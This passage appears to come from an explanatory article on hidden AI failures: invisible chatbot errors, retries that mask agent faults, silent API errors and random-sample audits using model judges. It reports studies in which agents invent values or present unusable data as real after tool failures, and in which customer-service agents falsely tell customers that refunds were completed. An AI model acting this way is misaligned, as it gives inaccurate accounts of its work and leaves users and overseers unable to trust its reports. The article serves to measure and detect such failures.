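| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| All conversations in which the user reacted to a failure | 3% | 50% |
| All conversations with only invisible failures | 21% | 14% |

Highly skilled users had failures 2.7 times as often as the least skilled users, but reacted to failures about 14 times as often. The least skilled users had more failures that were completely hidden, yet an operator that watched only for reactions would conclude that its product almost never failed them.

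Skilled users probably had more failures because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. 36% of skilled users' conversations had no failure, compared with 76% for the least skilled. Potts and Sudhof also report that skilled users were more successful, which is true only after adjusting for task complexity, the number of messages and the number of skilled behaviours. With these held constant, each step up in skill raised the odds of a conversation without failures by about 12% and doubled the odds that a failure was visible.

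Holding the number of messages constant is debatable, because a failure often makes a conversation longer, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect being measured. The link between skill and visible failures is also partly circular. The labelling model counted repeated refinement as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence, so users who pushed back were more likely to be rated as skilled. The study is good evidence that users who engage critically expose more failures, but weaker evidence that training people to use AI would lead them to expose more.

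Suppose a coding assistant for professionals gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and its users object to 78% of the errors. A homework helper for teenagers gives wrong answers 30% of the time, and its users object to 14% of them. The complaint rate is 7.8% for the coding assistant and 4.2% for the homework helper, so the homework helper looks nearly twice as good even though it is wrong three times as often.

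A product's design also changes complaint rates. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners were better at detecting logical errors when a chatbot gave shorter answers. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, though this had mixed effects on their learning. A company that shortened its chatbot's answers might therefore receive more complaints even if the number of errors stayed the same.

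### What indirect signals detect

Few people rate answers, so operators also look for implicit feedback, which is behaviour that suggests an answer was good or bad. Each kind of behaviour reveals some errors but can also occur for other reasons.

Rephrased requests are probably the most natural place to start looking for these errors. A user who asks for the same thing twice may have received a bad answer, but may also have written an unclear request or changed their mind. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They had a model sort the negative feedback in real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone asking the same question.

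Erdal describes WildChat users who suspected an error and tested the chatbot by asking it a question whose answer they already knew. In a log, such a test looks like an ordinary question rather than feedback.

Automatic detection adds its own mistakes. On fully labelled conversations, Liu and colleagues' detector, which used the older model GPT-4o-mini, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would therefore find 36 and wrongly flag about 23 messages without feedback. To check whether rephrasing indicates errors in a particular product, a reviewer can judge the first answer against ground truth without seeing the rephrased request, which would reveal that the user was unhappy.

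The tone of a user's next message is a related signal. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the sentiment of developers' messages and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text.

The model's labels matched human labels for 75% of the messages checked. But the sample had 50 messages from each category, although most messages overall were neutral, so this figure doesn't show how many unhappy messages the model would miss in ordinary use. Tone also measures how developers felt about the code, so it can miss a subtle bug in code they were delighted with.

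Edits to a draft are the most informative signal when they are available, because they can show exactly what the user changed. But many edits are matters of taste, as with the clinic's letters, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since a new greeting may change twenty words and a corrected dose only one digit. Reviewers can sort the changes in a sample of edited drafts into corrections, preferences and new information, and they should also check some unedited drafts.

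Many users edit somewhere else, though. If the tenant copies the lease letter into a word processor and fixes the notice period there, the chatbot's operator sees only the copying and may well count it as a success. Conversely, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that satisfied users often don't copy an answer, and that people rarely copy anything in casual conversation. One person interviewed for *Feedback by Design* admitted to copying and pasting answers without thinking when short of time. So copied answers should be checked like any others before anyone treats copying as a sign of correctness.

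Abandonment is much harder to interpret, because a conversation ends the same way whether the user is satisfied, fed up or interrupted. It may be more informative over longer periods. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. An operator can ask a random sample of people who left whether they got what they needed, and have a reviewer check the last answer each of them received, because some who say yes will have believed a wrong answer.

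Switching to another tool is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than leaving. One of the experienced users in *Feedback by Design* described moving between models until one solved the problem. But people also switch because they have reached a usage limit or like to compare answers. The operator of the first chatbot usually can't see the switch. An employer that provides several tools might, with its staff's agreement, find requests that they sent to one tool and then to another within a few minutes. Reviewers could then check both answers, since the second may be no better than the first.

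An operator that uses any such signal to find errors also has to check cases without it. Suppose users rephrase a request in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. Reviewers check 200 of these and find errors in 120, or 60%. They also check 200 of the other 9,000 and find errors in 20, or 10%. That suggests about 600 errors in the conversations with rephrasing and 900 in the rest, so the signal catches only 40% of the errors, even though most of the conversations it flags contain errors. If the reviewers had checked only the flagged conversations, they would not have known about the other 900 errors.

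### When people stop reporting

A signal that works today may weaken as users learn what happens to their feedback. Some of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* stopped correcting a chatbot once it had got basic things wrong more than twice. Others complained that it apologised and then repeated the same answer.

*Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (UXmatters, 2026), by a researcher who interviews business users of AI tools, describes the same thing over longer periods. Users override a recommendation and see it again the next time, or report an error and hear nothing back. After a few such experiences, they stop overriding and reporting, and some keep private spreadsheets to work around the tool. The article gives no counts, so it can't show how widespread this is, but its account fits the interviews well.

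Reports then fall while errors stay the same. A manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement, especially if people use the tool as much as before.

One way to identify users who have given up on feedback is to ask when they last corrected the tool and what they would change about it. According to UXmatters, people who still expect their feedback to matter usually have a specific answer, while those who have given up often struggle to think of one. The article recommends telling users what happened to each report. If that works, users will report more errors, and the operator's observed failure rate will probably rise for a while.

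## Errors that AI agents retry or cover with a plausible answer

When an AI agent works through a task in several steps, errors can occur and disappear before anyone sees them, whereas a chatbot user can at least see a bad answer.

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself. Many of those steps are tool calls, which are requests to another program, such as a database query, a web search or an instruction to issue a refund. If a call fails or a check rejects its result, the agent or the software around it may retry the call or use a fallback, such as a different model or yesterday's copy of the data.

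Suppose a retailer's agent sends managers a sales total every morning. On Monday the database times out, the agent retries, and the total is right. On Tuesday the database returns half the rows without an error message. The agent adds them up and sends a total that is far too low. The retailer's log shows a completed task on both days.

### How retries change the failure rate that operators see

Suppose each attempt at a task fails 20% of the time, and the software notices every failure and allows up to four attempts. If the attempts are independent, a task fails visibly only when all four fail, which happens in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of tasks. For a failure rate of f per attempt, the mean number of attempts per task is (1 − f⁴) / (1 − f).

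| Failures per attempt | Tasks that fail visibly | Mean attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 2.56% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 12.96% | 2.18 |

An agent that retries its errors can still complete more than 97% of its tasks when its failure rate per attempt doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of attempts rises by 30%, so the decline is easier to see in the computing bill than in the success rate.

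The table assumes that the software notices every failure. Suppose instead that the 20% failure rate consists of 15% that a check detects and 5% that it misses. The software retries only after a detected failure. The check detects failures on all four attempts in 0.05% of tasks, so a dashboard that counts completed tasks shows 99.95% success. But 5 of every 85 results that pass the check are wrong, so about 5.9% of tasks end with a wrong answer.

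More retries would not reduce the 5.9%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that, with the same model and check, the share of errors among accepted results does not depend on the number of retries. Reducing that share requires a better model or a better check. Even small shares add up over long tasks. By the paper's formula, to guarantee that 95% of 100-step tasks are right at every step, no more than about one in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong at each step.

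Counting attempts does not reveal a rise in undetected failures. If undetected failures double from 5% to 10% and detected failures stay at 15%, the dashboard still shows 99.95% and the mean number of attempts stays at 1.18. However, the share of tasks that end with a wrong result doubles to 11.8%.

### When failures are correlated

Real attempts are rarely independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collected published results for agents that fix software bugs. One agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 98.6% within three, but it solved 81.2%. Another agent, which started afresh each time, solved 33.2% on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected from independent attempts.

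Yang attributes the first gap to contamination, meaning that the failed attempt stays in the text the agent reads on its next attempt and leads it astray. This is plausible, and practitioners report it, but the data are weak evidence for it. Yang set the contamination level in his model to reproduce the 81.2%, so the close fit does not test this explanation. The agent with fresh starts had an even larger gap, which Yang attributes to some tasks being much harder than others, and this could also explain the first gap.

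Hard tasks are a serious problem for measurement because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. Suppose the agent always fails on one fifth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so its failure rate is still 20%, and the check still catches three out of four wrong answers. The figures after one attempt are the same as before, but after four attempts they are very different.

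| | One attempt | Four attempts, independent failures | Four attempts, failures all on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80% | 94.1% | 80% |
| Wrong answer that passes the check | 5% | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| Visible failure | 15% | 0.05% | 6.3% |

In the last column, the retries have turned visible failures into hidden ones without producing any more right answers. An operator who added retries and saw visible failures drop from 15% to 6.3% would naturally take this for an improvement. Real agents probably fall between the last two columns, depending partly on whether the check keeps catching the same mistake.

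Retries can also cause failures. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes 100 agents that shared a connection to a model provider. After a momentary error, all 100 retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's limit every time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, though these failures were visible.

### Gray failure

Engineers who run large computing services had a version of this problem before AI agents existed. In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues at Microsoft called it gray failure, which is when a component degrades without stopping outright. *Gray failure*, a blog review of their paper, gives examples such as random loss of network packets and severe slowdowns. In *Gray Failure*, a talk about Microsoft's cloud service, Li and Huang (2024) named its key feature "differential observability", meaning that an application has problems that the system's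 failure detectors may miss. For example, a server might take a minute to answer every real query, but a detector would still report it as healthy if it answered a one-word health check at once.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a failure of this kind in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to clear the agent's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. The agent kept working but repeatedly lost track of why it was doing its tasks, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April and credited users' reports.

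An agent's ability to recover from mistakes can hide a fault from tests. In September 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed an earlier decline in quality partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### False answers after a tool fails

An agent that lacks the data it needs can still produce a fluent answer, so the user may not notice the problem as they would notice the delay from a slow server.

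Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. They compared the answers from 2,100 such runs with the known correct answers.

| Model | Confident false answer | Correct answer | Admitted failure or no answer |
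|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

An operator who looked only at the last column would rank Claude Haiku 4.5 first. DeepSeek-V4 looks worse in that column because it admitted more of its failures, but it gave more correct answers and far fewer false ones.

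The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. When the tool refused access outright, the rate was 15.3% for files the agent had no permission to read and 13.2% for a missing login. In one run with partial data, an agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The real effect of partial data may be larger, because in some of the main study's partial-data runs the tool's output was too short to cut.

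Most of the false answers came with little or no retrying. Among faults that persisted however often the agent tried, 20.7% of runs with at most one retry ended in a false answer, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more. The difference probably arises because agents retry when they can see that a call has failed, not because retrying makes them more honest. The count covers only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so those runs all fall in the low-retry group. For outright refusals, the share of false answers was between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries. The most misleading faults therefore tend to produce tasks that finish quickly, with no retries in the log.

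*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) reports an even sharper contrast in Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The researchers made every tool return unusable data. When the tool also reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer, defined as inventing a value, presenting the unusable one as real, or blaming a restriction that didn't exist. When the tool reported "ok", the share of dishonest answers depended on what was wrong with the data, and it reached 45.3% when the value had been blacked out. The researchers also examined the standard instructions that nine agent frameworks give their models, and none covered what to do when a tool fails.

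All of these percentages come from runs with a deliberately introduced fault, so they don't measure the share of ordinary answers that are false. That share also depends on how often tools fail and in what way.

### Tools that return the wrong data without an error

Agents often get data through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and an API can return misleading data without reporting an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success code and misleading data. Some ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. Others dropped a filter with a typo in its value, or returned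 fewer records than requested. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes commercial APIs that drop filters in the same way, and agents that weaken their own requests to fit what an API's documentation can express.

Dip and colleagues then built a test catalogue of 400 records and asked agents to count those that met two or three conditions. Faults in the catalogue's software produced wrong counts, and repeating a query returned the same wrong count. The agents could not inspect the records directly. Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which the researchers class as frontier models, reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs.

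The study's guard, SilentGuard, makes the decision instead of the model. It sends the API extra queries whose answers must add up. Suppose a catalogue has 200 human samples, of which 50 are from livers. A working API returns 50 for human liver samples, 150 for human samples from elsewhere, and 200 for all human samples, so the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the liver condition returns 200 for all three queries, which fails the check, and the guard withholds the count from the agent.

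With the guard, wrong answers from the three GPT-5.6 models fell from an average of 70.2% to 0.5%, and their accuracy on tasks without a fault did not fall. But the guard mostly works by making the agent say that it can't determine the count. In a parallel test with seven open models, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is still a big gain for measurement, because an operator can count refusals.

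Two simpler protections helped little or not at all. Sending every call twice left 74.4% of the open models' answers wrong, no better than doing nothing, because the fault was present both times. Warning the model that a count had failed the check left 70.1% wrong, because the models usually reported the suspect count anyway.

The guard catches only faults that break its sums. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the method, and the guard cut wrong answers on those from 61.1% to 24.5%. They can't release the logs of the GPT-5.6 runs, which ran on the internal platform of the drug company Genentech.

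### Twenty-two hidden failures in a working system

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes such failures outside the laboratory. Its author, independent researcher Wei Wu, runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through chat apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

One incident began when a malformed character made a request to a language model fail. A script saved the resulting error messages where notes for the next model should have been. That model turned the messages into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine briefing.

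In another incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed. The fallback filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file recorded that the model had written it. The review looked plausible enough that the error went undetected for weeks. In the 60-day failure, the operating system kept blocking a backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

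A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered roughly 70% of the failures, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks at the time. The tests look ineffective partly because Wu selected hidden failures, which excludes any that a test caught at once. A more informative review of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks added afterwards would mostly or entirely prevent 13 from recurring.

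The study covers one system. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build and operate that system, and no outsider repeated the classification. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A busier owner might have found fewer of these failures or found them later. The study is good evidence that a heavily tested agent system can fail for weeks unnoticed, but it can't show how often other systems do.

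Wu (2026) then tried to automate the reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a program that scans the assistant's output using five fixed rules and sends anything suspicious to a language model. The rules caught all six examples of the failures they were based on but none of four new kinds. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 had left nothing in the output for a person or program to find; a job that never ran, for example, produces no text.

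The program raised no alerts in 12 days of full operation, so Wu reports its precision for that period as undefined. The program itself also failed silently ten times during the project. In one case, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and wrongly reported that the document had been cut short.

### Fault tolerance is supposed to hide faults

An engineer could fairly object that retries and fallbacks are meant to hide faults, so an error that never reaches the user isn't worth counting. Nobody wants an alert each time a network drops a packet, and Monday's sales total was right.

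Many faults can be masked without harm, provided the final result is right, the extra attempt has no lasting side effects, and the system can still absorb as many faults as its operator thinks it can. Monday's retry meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on how many retries the agent needed last week.

A repair can look successful and still give a wrong result. Dip and colleagues tried a version of their guard that recounted by another route when a count failed its check. On the six new kinds of fault, it marked 49 wrong repaired counts as verified, which would have left a user worse off than an error message.

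Retries can also have side effects. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry would then charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents duplicated far fewer actions when they checked the state of the system they were calling before retrying. It also points out that an agent can reach the correct outcome by an unsafe route, which a success rate doesn't show.

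Payment systems often use an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognize a repeated request. This works only if the agent reuses the same key when it retries. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), one GPT-5.6 model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when a spare key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the spare was described as "Candidate recovery key".

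The loss of a safety margin is harder to notice because every individual result may be fine. The agent whose failures per attempt rose from 20% to 40% over months still completes 97.4% of its tasks, because it has four attempts at each one. Then someone halves the limit to two attempts to save money. They expect 4% of tasks to fail, based on the old rate, but 16% do because the retries had hidden the decline.

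Cloud engineers have found that more redundancy can reduce availability, as StorageMojo's *how high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) notes in its discussion of the gray failure paper. This could happen because a request that needs more servers is more likely to reach a slow one. If each server has a 1% chance of being slow without anyone knowing, a request that needs 10 servers has about a 10% chance of reaching a slow one, and a request that needs 100 has a 63% chance.

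The engineer is right that users don't need to know about a masked fault, but someone still has to count it. A system can hide every dropped connection from its users while still recording each one for its operators.

### What to log

The first-attempt failure rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's first try is wrong. The software's own checks detect only some of these failures. In the example above, they detected failures on 15% of tasks, while the full rate was 20%. To estimate the rest, an operator has to keep first attempts, including those the software rejected, and compare a random sample with ground truth. The sample will also reveal correct results that the check rejected, which the arithmetic above left out.

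Attempts per task are easy to record if every attempt is logged under the same task identifier. Without one, they are hard to count, because the agent, its framework and the connection to the model provider may each retry independently. If each layer allows three attempts, a single step can produce 27 calls. The log should show the distribution of attempts as well as the mean. A mean of 1.3 could come from 30% of tasks needing a second attempt, or from 10% of tasks reaching a limit of four. The second pattern suggests that there is a group of tasks the agent can't do, where wrong answers are most likely to go unnoticed.

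For each fallback, the log should record what failed, what replaced it, and whether the person receiving the answer was told. It should also list planned steps that never ran. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a workflow built with the LangGraph framework. In 3 of 19 failure scenarios, the workflow dropped a step without an error or a warning and then finished normally. The paper's own design logs every change of route.

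Agents can record some of these errors themselves. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to state before answering whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and a text search can count the reported failures. This method depends on the model recognising that the data are unusable. If an API ignored a filter and returned a plausible count, the model would probably still write OK.

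Final answers also need checking against the raw tool outputs, because the agent's summary may leave out the problem. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. The code looked for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculated totals. The monitor cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, false answers fell only slightly, from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half of the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

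When an agent's job is to change something, the operator should check whether the change happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45% to 48% of the airline and retail conversations where the agent failed, it told the customer that it had completed the task. These false claims occurred in about a tenth of all conversations. In one example, the agent announced a refund of $686 that the database didn't contain. In telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failures, although those tasks may have differed in other ways too. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims, so operators should check the database.

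For the retailer's sales total, a separate query could count the sales the database recorded that day. If the count is 4,000 and the agent received 2,000 rows, the log should record the task as failed, even though no tool reported an error and the agent needed only one attempt.

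## Auditing a random sample of uncontested cases

An insurer has to open the files to learn which denials were wrong, whereas the retailer can check its sales total with a second query. In the earlier example, an insurer's system denied 10,000 claims, patients appealed 1,000 of the denials, and reviewers overturned 800. Auditing a few hundred of the other 9,000 files, chosen at random, is enough to estimate the share of those 9,000 denials that were wrong.

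### The procedure

1. Define the error in writing. The insurer might count a denial as wrong if the request met the coverage rules, judged on all medical records that existed on the day of the denial. This definition settles in advance what to do when the patient's doctor forgot to attach a document. The insurer also needs a category for files that reviewers can't settle.
2. List every case from the period. A denial that isn't on the list can't enter the sample, so it helps to compare the list with a separate count, such as the number of denial letters sent.
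3. Divide the cases by how they ended. The insurer has three groups: denials that reviewers overturned on appeal, denials that they upheld, and denials that nobody appealed.
4. Draw cases at random within each group, using a computer, before anyone looks at the files. Taking the first 300 complete files would leave out the patients with the messiest records.
5. Hide the system's answer from reviewers where possible. The insurer can give physicians the request and the medical records without the decision. If every file in the pile is a denial, the physicians will soon guess the answer, so the pile should include some approved requests. These also provide an estimate of wrong approvals.
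6. Weight the results back, so that each group counts in proportion to its real size.

Reviewers have to see the AI's output when that output is what they are reviewing, as with a police report. They can still listen to the recording and write down the main facts before they read the report.

The insurer should also correct the wrong denials the audit finds. It should log those corrections separately from appeals, or the audit will seem to have raised the surfacing rate.

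### From 300 files to a failure rate

Suppose the insurer draws 300 of the 9,000 unappealed denials, and physicians find that 60 were wrong. That is 20%, which suggests about 1,800 wrong denials in the whole group.

| How the denial ended | Denials | Share wrong | Estimated wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned on appeal | 800 | 100% (assumed) | 800 |
| Upheld on appeal | 200 | 0% (assumed) | 0 |
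| Not appealed | 9,000 | 20% (from the sample) | 1,800 |
| All denials | 10,000 | 26% | 2,600 |

The true failure rate is therefore about 26%, compared with an observed rate of 8% and an overturn rate of 80%. The surfacing rate is 800 out of 2,600, or 31%.

In general, if W is a group's share of all cases and p is the share of its sampled cases that were wrong, then:

estimated failure rate = sum of (W × p) over all groups

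standard error = √( sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n over all groups )

Here n is the number of cases sampled from the group. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the insurer repeated the audit with a new random sample. In this example, only the unappealed group contributes to the standard error, so it equals 0.9 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 22% to 30%, so the surfacing rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 36%.

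The weights greatly affect the estimated failure rate. Without them, if the insurer pooled the 300 audited files with the 1,000 appeals, it would count 860 wrong denials out of 1,300 and report a failure rate of 66%.

If all 200 upheld denials were wrong, the total would be 28%. Auditors can replace the table's two assumed percentages with estimates by sampling perhaps 50 files from each appealed group. This is particularly worthwhile if the insurer often overturns denials for reasons unrelated to the merits.

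### When the reviewers make mistakes

The physicians who check the 300 files will also make some mistakes. Their sensitivity is the share of wrong denials that they recognise as wrong. Their specificity is the share of correct denials that they recognise as correct. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that works equally well for reviewers:

corrected share = (share marked wrong + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

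With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, the insurer's 20% becomes (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 18.75%. The estimate for all denials falls from 26% to about 24.9%.

Suppose 56 of the 300 denials were wrong. The physicians would recognise about 48 of them and wrongly mark about 12 of the 244 correct denials as errors, which gives the 60 they reported. The 12 false errors would outnumber the 8 real ones they missed, so the raw count would be slightly too high.

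The correction also widens the interval, partly because nobody knows the physicians' sensitivity and specificity exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share marked wrong and θ is the corrected share. The insurer estimated the sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ denials known to be wrong, and the specificity, q₀, from m₀ denials known to be correct. If it used 100 of each, the standard error for the unappealed group is 3.7 points, and the interval for all denials is about 18% to 31%.

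Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, because about four fifths of the unappealed denials are correct. The insurer would therefore do better to test its physicians on more correct denials than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to find the best split.

Finding cases with known answers is the hard part. A senior panel could spend several hours on each of 100 denials from the audit, but only about 20 would be wrong, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. Old cases with a settled answer are easier to collect, but they may also be easier to judge.

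Reviewers' false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If only 1% of denials were wrong, the same physicians would mark 5.8% as wrong, and about 85% of those marks would be mistaken. Having another physician check every file marked wrong would then take little extra work and considerably improve specificity.

### How many cases to check

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many cases are checked and hardly at all on how many are in the group. A sample of 300 is about as informative for 9 million denials as for 9,000.

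| Cases checked | 95% margin if 20% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.1% |

The last column uses the rule that if reviewers find no errors in n random cases, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n. If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error in the sample. The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 85% of errors, the limit rises to about 3.5/n.

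An audit that finds no errors can be quite weak evidence that there are none. About 0.04% of the English speed cameras' activations were wrong. An auditor who checked 300 random activations would have had an 88% chance of finding no errors, and would have needed to check about 6,800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### When to oversample suspicious cases

If errors are rare but cluster in a recognisable group, the auditor can draw more cases from that group. Suppose a system produces 10,000 uncontested outputs, and 500 look suspicious because users rephrased their request or an agent needed several attempts. If 20% of the suspicious outputs and 0.5% of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is about 1.5%.

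| How the auditor divides 400 checks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Drawn from all outputs alike | 0.60 points |
| 100 suspicious, 300 others | 0.44 points |
| 350 suspicious, 50 others | 0.95 points |

If 100 of the 400 checks go to suspicious cases, the audit is as precise as a simple random sample of almost 800. If 350 do, it is less precise than it would be without oversampling, because the remaining 50 checks are far too few to measure the errors in the 9,500 ordinary outputs, which contain about a third of the total. For estimating the overall error rate, the best number of checks for each group is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is a rough guess of the group's error rate.

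Oversampling also makes sense when the aim is to collect examples of errors for engineers to study, or when errors in one group are especially harmful. Whatever the reason for oversampling, the auditor has to define "suspicious" before drawing the sample, give every case some chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The formula above becomes unreliable when a group has only one or two errors, and a statistician would use an exact interval instead.

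### Letting a model judge every case

Physicians are expensive, so the insurer may want a language model to read all 9,000 files. The simplest approach is to report the share of denials the model marks as wrong, but that share is usually biased. Lee and colleagues describe a model judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the true share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 5%, the share this judge marks as wrong would fall only from 34% to 13%.

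Prediction-powered inference fixes this by combining the judge's labels for everything with human labels for a random part:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the unchecked cases − (judge's rate on the checked cases − humans' rate on the checked cases)

The bracketed term is the judge's average excess, measured on cases where the true answers are known. Suppose physicians check 300 of the 9,000 denials and mark 60 as wrong (20%). The judge marks 66 of the same 300 as wrong (22%), so its excess is 2 percentage points. The judge marks 21% of the remaining 8,700 denials as wrong. Subtracting the 2-point excess gives an estimate of 19% for the unappealed group, or about 1,710 wrong denials. Adding the 800 overturned denials brings the total to about 2,510, a failure rate of 25.1%.

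How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with the physicians about individual files. If it flagged as wrong 12 denials that the physicians considered correct and missed 6 that they considered wrong, the standard error for the unappealed group would be 1.5 points. Without the judge, the physicians would have had to review about 730 files instead of 300 to match that. If the judge flagged 36 correct denials and missed 9 wrong ones, the standard error would be 2.2 points, hardly better than the 2.3 points from the physicians' labels alone.

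A refinement called PPI++ gets more out of a mediocre judge by multiplying its contribution by a factor λ:

estimated rate = humans' rate on the checked cases + λ × (judge's rate on the unchecked cases − judge's rate on the checked cases)

This is the same as the formula above when λ = 1, and the judge has no influence when λ = 0. For the judge with 45 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points.

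### Which correction to use

The insurer could also treat the judge like a fallible physician and apply Rogan and Gladen's formula. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this formula in large samples. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels and without further assumptions, no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

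Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when the human-checked cases contain a different share of errors from the rest. This holds as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. It is a serious advantage for an operator that borrows human labels from an old project. In a random audit, the checked cases come from the same list as the unchecked ones, so the problem doesn't arise and prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

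Borrowed labels can also mislead because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan and Gladen's correction, with one set of human labels for both models, put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for it.

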